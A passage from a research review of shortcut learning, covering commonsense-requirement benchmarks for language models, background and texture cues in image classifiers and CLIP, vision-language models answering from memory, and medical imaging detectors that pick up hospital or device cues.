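Only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded the score for people, which is somewhat too high because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the benchmark. All ten models were more likely to apply a requirement that was absent than to miss one that was present. Tests that use only the first version therefore make every model look better than it is, and they can change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on that version but fourth on selectivity.

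Models still often missed requirements of the car wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. On average they chose the right action in 73% of these cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other types of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right.

The same approach shows when a remedy only seems to work. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including a prompt that asked for a list of necessary conditions. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement applied, but on questions where it did not, the model wrongly acted on the requirement 31 percentage points more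 often.

Models can make the same mistake when they grade answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using a description of the original requirement. When that requirement had been removed from the question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong.

### Requests that cannot be carried out

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests a related failure with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains numbers, such as costs or times, that could prompt the model to calculate an answer. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not give a plan or result that ignores it.

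The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Eight models scored below 30%. Average scores fell as requests included more irrelevant figures.

These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had already failed. When that model spotted a trap too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way of exposing weaknesses.

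Models often failed to apply knowledge they had. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but complied anyway in 44.0% of all cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. In one follow-up test, the researchers took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the original task. More than 90% of each model's responses were correct.

This is good evidence that the wording of a task can keep a model from acting on what it knows. But the follow-up covered only cases in which the model had shown some awareness of the problem, so it doesn't show how often a model that simply did the calculation lacked the knowledge.

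Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check first whether a task was feasible raised scores substantially. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any request impossible would also score higher. To show that the instruction helps, the test would need to include matching requests that are possible, as in CORE-100.

### Comparing rivers without using their lengths

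Researchers can check directly whether a model has the facts it needs to answer questions about sizes and quantities. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare quantities such as river lengths, building heights and city populations, and also to give the individual figures. If a model gives 2,800 km for the Danube and 6,600 km for the Nile but then says the Danube is longer, it has failed to use its own figures.

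This happened often. Every model would have been substantially more accurate if it had ranked the two items by its own figures instead of comparing them directly. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better figures than some much larger models but were worse at comparing the items.

The researchers then looked for the cues models used instead. Famous rivers tend to be long, so they selected questions in which fame agreed with the right answer exactly half the time. They did the same for the order of the names, how closely a name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own figures gave the right ranking. They also made these four factors independent of one another.

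Each cue's effect was measured by dividing a model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when it did not. A model that scored 80% in the first case and 40% in the second would have a ratio of 2. Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word associations. Preferences for famous names and certain positions thus persist in finished models, as expected from the phases of learning in OLMo-2.

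For the smallest models, a regression that used only these three cues predicted the answers better than the models' own figures did. The 32-billion-parameter models relied more on their figures, especially when these were accurate and far apart. Guessing that the more famous river is longer can be sensible when a model's figures are poor, but the smallest models used the cues about as readily when their figures were good.

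### Have scale and reasoning closed the gap?

In 2024, the evidence suggested that larger models were no better at avoiding shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviewed many studies in which scale did not help, and some in which larger models were more susceptible. Larger models may be more susceptible because they learn more from the examples in a prompt, including misleading patterns.

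Later results are more favourable. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models made better use of their own knowledge. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers in which the obvious answer is wrong. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and the newer GPT-5.4 70.7%. OpenAI may have changed much besides size between those two models, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

The effect of reasoning before answering varies widely:

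- In Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 percentage points. The models still contradicted their own figures, and some seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.
- In Tang's brainteasers, it added about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell in some categories, but each category has only five questions.
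- *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about very complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the events were plausible and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they were not. Gemini and DeepSeek models gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning made them more accurate without making them less dependent on plausibility.

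On the car wash question itself, reasoning often helps. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) tested four GPT models, from 5.2 to 5.5, in OpenAI's chat interface. With reasoning turned off, all four gave the same wrong answer, word for word, but all except GPT-5.4 passed with it turned on. Each result comes from a single run.

More recent models seem to answer the question correctly. In undated polls by Opper, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 all answered "drive". But Fable 5 also called it "a classic trick question", which suggests that the model may have encountered the question, or discussion of it, in training. Because the question had been publicized for months, a correct answer is weak evidence that models have improved in general.

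Results on less famous questions are mixed, and a model can do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100, slightly above that of the human raters, but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. GPT-5.4 ranked ninth of 10 on CORE-100 and fourth of 12 on SaliTrap. One likely reason is that CORE-100 offers the right answer as one of two options, while in SaliTrap a model has to object to the request unprompted. None of these benchmark studies included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they don't show whether the gap remains in the strongest current models.

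### Why these tests rarely show that pretraining is the cause

Models plausibly learned from web text to associate short distances with walking. McCoy and colleagues provide the strongest support for this kind of explanation, because they derived their predictions from the pretraining objective and then confirmed them. But they left fine-tuning out of their analysis, conjecturing that pretraining matters more because it lasts much longer.

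Later training could produce some of the same errors. Song and colleagues list instruction tuning as an alternative source of shortcuts. Fine-tuning that rewarded helpful-looking answers could explain why a model complies with a request it recognises as impossible. A model that acts on nonexistent requirements may have been trained on too many trick questions in which a hidden requirement did apply. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1's sensitivity to probable answers could arise as the model generates text or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

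These studies also did not measure the relevant patterns in the models' training text. Lehmann and colleagues estimated fame from page views, even for the OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public. Li and colleagues did not count how often web text recommends walking short distances, and they present their results only as descriptions of behaviour. The study of sentence patterns in released models relied on guesses about which templates the models had seen.

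Establishing the cause would require an experiment like the one in which Nadkarni and colleagues edited gendered pronouns in OLMo 2's pretraining text. For the car wash question, researchers could edit passages that recommend walking short distances, repeat part of the pretraining, and measure whether the model's preference for walking weakened. They would also have to repeat the same fine-tuning, because both stages shape the behaviour that users see.

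## Image recognition: backgrounds, textures and models trained on web images

Until about 2020, most image classifiers learned from pictures that people had labelled. Many newer models learn from unlabelled pictures, or from pictures and captions collected from the web, and developers now connect such models to language models that answer questions about images. Language processing went through a similar change, so researchers can use image recognition to check whether moving from labels to web data removes shortcuts.

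### Cows on beaches

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows, one on a pasture and two on a beach. Its top label for the pasture photograph was "cow", with 99% confidence. For one beach photograph it listed "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal, and for the other its closest label was "mammal".

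Beery and colleagues used camera traps to test how well a network recognizes animals at new sites. These cameras stay in one place and take a picture when an animal passes. The background at each site hardly changes, so a network can learn to associate it with the animals that usually appear there. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.1% of new pictures from those sites and 41.0% of pictures from nine other sites, although the overall mix of species was similar.

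Cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background and reduced the error rates to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. The error rate at new sites was still more than double. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites, so the experiment is better evidence of poor generalisation than of a background shortcut.

### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by shape, as people do. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. To separate these cues, the researchers made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

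They started with 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined objects with textures to make 1,280 new pictures. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose a category, after the researchers had told them that there was no right answer. This table shows how often each chose the category of the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

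| | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. A ResNet-50 can therefore learn to rely on shape, but it can classify ordinary photographs well without doing so.

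Relying on texture can do harm even though real cats don't have elephant skin. The network trained on repainted pictures was also more accurate on images distorted by added noise, and by every other kind of distortion tested except blurring, without having trained on any of them.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a data set that has become a standard test for background shortcuts. The task is to tell water birds from land birds in pictures made by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. About 95% of the water birds are on water, and about 95% of the land birds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a water bird on land.

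Failures on such a small group barely change the average score, so researchers also calculate accuracy for each combination of bird and background and report the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 scored 100% in every group on the training pictures, but on new pictures it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues did with artificial data.

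Sagawa and colleagues next added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every training picture. The network then misclassified many of the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on new ones, while average accuracy on new pictures was still 95.7%.

They also trained the network to lower the loss of whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. Without the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because once a network has fitted every training picture, no group has a high loss. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. The few exceptions therefore contained enough information for a much better rule, but ordinary training gave them too little weight.

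### Refitting the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A network could therefore fail on Waterbirds because it has no feature that distinguishes the two kinds of bird, or because it has one but gives it too little weight.

In an invented example of the second case, one feature is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and another is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. If the last layer gives them weights of 3 and 2, a water bird on land scores −3 + 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a land bird. Reducing the first weight to 1 changes the score to +1, which corrects the classification without changing the features.

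Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a simple method:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

They tried it on two sets of pictures and two of text:

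| Data set | Spurious cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MNLI (inference) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell in all four, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the cue helps with most pictures. The improvement was smaller for the text data, where the model was BERT.

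In another experiment, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on the standard data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test pictures and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%. Even this second network could recognise the birds, but it relied on the background when there was one.

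These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw Waterbirds. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the lower object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. When the digit always matched, refitting the last layer still worked well if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck.

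This qualifies the gradient starvation explanation of shortcuts. Starvation can stop a network from learning a core feature when the easy cue is never wrong and the core feature is much harder to learn. If the cue is wrong in even a few examples, the network often learns the core feature anyway but underuses it. Similarly, Warstadt and colleagues found that language models could represent grammatical features long before they relied on them more than on surface cues.

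Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights of the last layer rather than to the features. This explanation fits backgrounds better than textures. When they refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures, its share of shape choices rose only from 21.4% to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% of a network trained entirely on such pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also found that refitted networks remained susceptible to spurious cues, although the method could improve worst-group accuracy. Balancing the groups also requires knowing the cue, so the method is more useful for explaining known shortcuts than for preventing unknown ones.

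### Adding language to the labels

A label such as "water bird" does not tell a network what a water bird looks like. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tried to supply some of the missing information from a pretrained language model. Their explicit method encourages the network to represent two pictures as similar if the language model represents the descriptions of their classes as similar. Their implicit method passes each picture's features through a frozen part of a language model before the last layer. These were the accuracies on Waterbirds:

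| | Ordinary training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Land birds on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Water birds on water | 77.0% | 83.5% | 86.8% |
| Water birds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Every group improved, and Gowda and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness to shortcuts. For water birds, however, the gap between the two backgrounds did not shrink. It was 64 percentage points with ordinary training, 65 with the explicit method and 67 with the implicit one. The networks recognised water birds better on both backgrounds but depended on the background as much as before. For land birds, the gap narrowed by four or five points.

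The methods helped more on a version of CelebA in which nearly all the women in the training data were blonde. The implicit method raised accuracy on women with other hair colours from 27.7% to 53.8%. The result on Waterbirds may have been weak because the explicit method had only two class descriptions to work with, but that would not explain the implicit method's result.

### Learning without labels

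Other models learn from language on a much larger scale, or without any labels. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures with their captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from pictures alone, by training a network to represent two crops of the same picture similarly. Any cue that helps match a caption or a crop is legitimate in this training, just as any helpful cue is in language model pretraining.

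Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, took pairs of pictures that these models represented as similar and traced the similarity back to parts of each picture. CLIP represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo printed in the corner. A medical version of CLIP also relied on text in X-ray images. In photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

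The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' features and tested them on data where the cue no longer helped. Adding the logo to every truck picture lowered the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. On fish pictures that all contained people, with the classes balanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained on labels was generally more stable.

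Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, so a network can match the crops by the person alone. Writing and faces help CLIP because captions often refer to them. This explanation is plausible, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins did rely on the truck instead of the logo. But CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

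Their last example is a simple inspection program that uses no gradient descent. It judges a product defective if the product's picture differs too much, pixel by pixel, from pictures of sound products. Part of that difference came from fine detail that had nothing to do with defects. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing pictures, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation can't explain this shortcut, because they describe how networks learn.

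### CLIP and unusual backgrounds

CLIP was considered robust because it did well on altered versions of ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that those tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Wang, Lin and colleagues designed a test called CounterAnimal around CLIP's weaknesses instead. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, sorted by background. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which one particular CLIP model did best and worst. They included an animal only if the model's accuracy on those backgrounds differed by more than five points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

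They then tested many other models. Here is a selection, with the model used to choose the photographs in the first row:

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million web pictures | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million web pictures | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2 billion web pictures | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
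| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | 2 billion web pictures | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | 2 billion web pictures | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 billion strictly filtered web pictures | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

Training the same model design on five times as many pictures narrowed the gap by less than one point. Larger models and stricter data filtering narrowed it much more. Wang and colleagues suggest that bigger collections contain the same correlations. This fits Gardner and colleagues' argument that collecting more data in the same way does not remove a bias.

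They also argue that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against spurious correlations. They prove that a simplified, linear version of CLIP relies on the background when the background is a strong signal and almost always agrees with the caption. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which 80% of the objects in each class had a particular background colour, and found that training with captions made it no more robust than ordinary training with labels.

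The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is less convincing. Wang and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are more robust to the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, but the test was made from one CLIP model's failures, so it will tend to be harder for other CLIP models than for ImageNet classifiers. Some of the hard photographs may also be difficult for any model. A vulture is easier to see against the sky than in a tree, and even the ImageNet classifiers did worse on the hard group. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), by other researchers, argues more generally that a drop in accuracy need not mean that a model relies on the background.

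Waterbirds avoids part of this problem because the same birds appear on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had therefore learned from web captions to rely somewhat on backgrounds, although its accuracy on its worst group was higher than that of Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network, which was trained on the biased pictures themselves.

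*From What to How* (2025) also found that CLIP was more robust to spurious visual cues than simple classifiers trained on labels, but much more easily misled by text in images. Training on captioned web images thus seems to weaken some shortcuts while introducing others that help match images to captions.

### Counting from memory

A vision language model feeds the output of an image network into a language model, so it can use knowledge from text to answer questions about a picture. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether models would rely on that knowledge even when the picture contradicted it. They edited pictures to give animals an extra leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, added or removed rows on game boards, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

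This is a paired test with pictures. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracies were:

| What the models had to judge | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Animals' legs | 2.1% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
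| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Shapes in one cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |

The models' average accuracy was 17.05%, including a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they did about as well as chance. In 75.7% of cases, the models gave the answer that would be right for the familiar version, so most of the errors were not random miscounts.

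Perfect scores on the original pictures show very little about counting, because a model could get them all right from memory. Some of the errors on altered pictures also come from poor counting. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of familiar answers fell by more than half, to 35.1%. About a quarter of the answers were then neither right nor familiar.

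The image networks seem to detect the extra legs. A simple classifier trained on the output of such networks could determine the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. The rest of the model did not use this information, just as the last layer did not on Waterbirds. This evidence has to come from other models because the internal activity of the five commercial models is not public.

The familiar answers probably come from knowledge learned from text. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points. The patterned grids had no familiar version because the researchers had invented them, yet more than half of the models' errors on them matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. A regularity within the picture can therefore mislead a model just as a memorised fact can.

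Telling the models to rely only on the picture or to check their answers hardly helped. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but beyond that point accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. In two families of open models, the larger versions gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok 4, released later in 2025.

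### Answering without the picture

Researchers can also test what a model takes from an image by withholding the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying them. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average.

They also gave four models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. That figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% with the images and guesses at random without them would keep 31% of its accuracy.

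Many questions in image benchmarks can be answered from the text alone. *MMGist* (2026) reports image-free accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D (questions about diagrams) and 51.2% on MMMU (university-level questions). It attributes this to wording or options that give the answer away and to questions that require only general knowledge. For video, *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that models could answer about half of the questions in widely used benchmarks from the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model that outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays it could not see.

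GPT-5.1 did considerably worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers often use the first kind of prompt, which admits that the image is missing, to find questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some.

Filtering out questions that language models can answer without the picture, as MMStar does, still seems to help. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that the models it examined were exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of MMStar's remaining questions, compared with 17.0% expected by chance. The need for a picture also varies widely within a single benchmark. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the images barely changed the scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 points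 on others. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without any images.

These experiments show that a benchmark permits a shortcut, as did the classifier that guessed inference labels from the second sentence alone, but not that a model ignores the picture when it has one. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) tested this more directly by removing only part of the image information. Scores on a popular test for hallucinated objects hardly fell, but the models' internal support for the right answer could weaken even when the answer stayed the same. So the models were using the picture to some extent, and the test was too coarse to detect it.

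The altered animals and logos are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the correct count in those pictures differs from the familiar one. But Vo and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results can't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 still answer from memory instead of counting.

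## Medicine, speech, chemistry and game-playing agents: case reports

Researchers have also documented shortcuts outside image and language benchmarks, most thoroughly in medicine. Some of the cues behind these shortcuts came from pooling examples collected in different places, some from the way people made the negative examples, and some from a pattern in the environment that held throughout training. The source of a cue affects which tests can reveal the shortcut and which changes to the data can remove it.

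### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana as an external test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of the NIH ones and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

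A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart. The same network had an AUC of only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. In the pooled data, 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so a rule based only on the hospital ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time. Together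 these give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule, which would do no better than guessing in Indiana.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the token was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

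Training at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

A network that can recognise a hospital need not use it to predict disease. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only its distribution between the two sources changed:

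| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly pneumonia was associated with the hospital, the better the networks seemed to perform when tested at the hospitals they were trained on. When those hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the performance gap between them and Indiana almost disappeared. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the last column is imprecise, but the experiment is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815.

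That drop has other possible causes. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from people too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai also used a program that labelled an X-ray as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so the labelling probably strengthened a link that pooling the data had created.

### Knee X-rays and beer

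Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The researchers did not believe that knees contain this information. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on patterns such as differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. The same team had earlier found that patients and their outcomes varied considerably between clinical centres (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024). Recognising the centre could therefore help a network predict many things about a patient, probably including diet.

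Removing the cues helped only slightly, because the networks then relied on different ones. They could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray.

The evidence for a shortcut here is the absurdity of the task rather than a measured drop in accuracy at a new hospital. Some of the accuracy might also come from sex or body build, which can affect both a knee X-ray and how much beer someone drinks. Even so, if a network can predict beer drinking from a knee X-ray, predicting some other trait from a scan is weak evidence that the trait leaves a physical sign.

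### Do newer medical models still recognise the hospital?

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. In pathology, such models learn from microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently, so the colours can reveal where a slide came from, much as spelling and layout can for a web page.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and found that all strongly represented the medical centre. Biological features outweighed the centre's features in only one model, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other classes from the same centre.

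Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the models' representations did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

Medical classifiers can also go wrong by recognising the device that took an image. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes classifiers for peripheral artery disease that used images from two devices. When one device had imaged a larger share of the healthy patients in the training data, the classifier worked well only on test data with the same imbalance or a stronger one. A classifier trained without the imbalance performed consistently on every test set.

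### COVID-19 detectors with negatives from another source

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so several groups collected positive examples from scientific papers and websites and took negative examples from large existing collections. Every systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly, and a model could classify every image in these datasets correctly by identifying its source. This was not possible in Zech and colleagues' study, because both hospitals had patients with and without pneumonia.

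DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a data set of this kind from 408 positive X-rays and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also assembled a second from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its positives and negatives came from the same region but still from separate collections. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the results for the main network:

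| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and the NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the networks lost at least half of their advantage over chance. Nine other designs, including three that other groups developed specifically for COVID-19, showed similar drops.

To find the cues, the researchers first mapped the regions that most affected each prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then swapped markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate that the negative X-ray was positive rose from about one in a million to about 50%, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Repeating the swaps on a random sample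 of X-rays confirmed that the network used the markers throughout the data.

Cropping the pictures to remove the markers did not improve accuracy at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues think the networks switched to other cues, as in the knee study. Training instead on positives and negatives from the same hospitals over the same period raised the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80, although this training set was only about one-twentieth the size of the Valencia set.

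A test at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. In both data sets, COVID-19 was more common among the men than among the women, and the networks could easily learn to determine a patient's sex. A network that gave men higher scores would therefore gain some accuracy on the outside data without detecting any sign of disease. DeGrave and colleagues could not directly measure how much of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they judged from several experiments that it was only a minority.

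### Silence and fake speech

In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) studied data from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions for fake-speech detectors. They noticed that the length of the silence in a recording tended to correlate with whether the speech was genuine. This may be because the programs that generate fake speech leave different pauses than people do when recorded.

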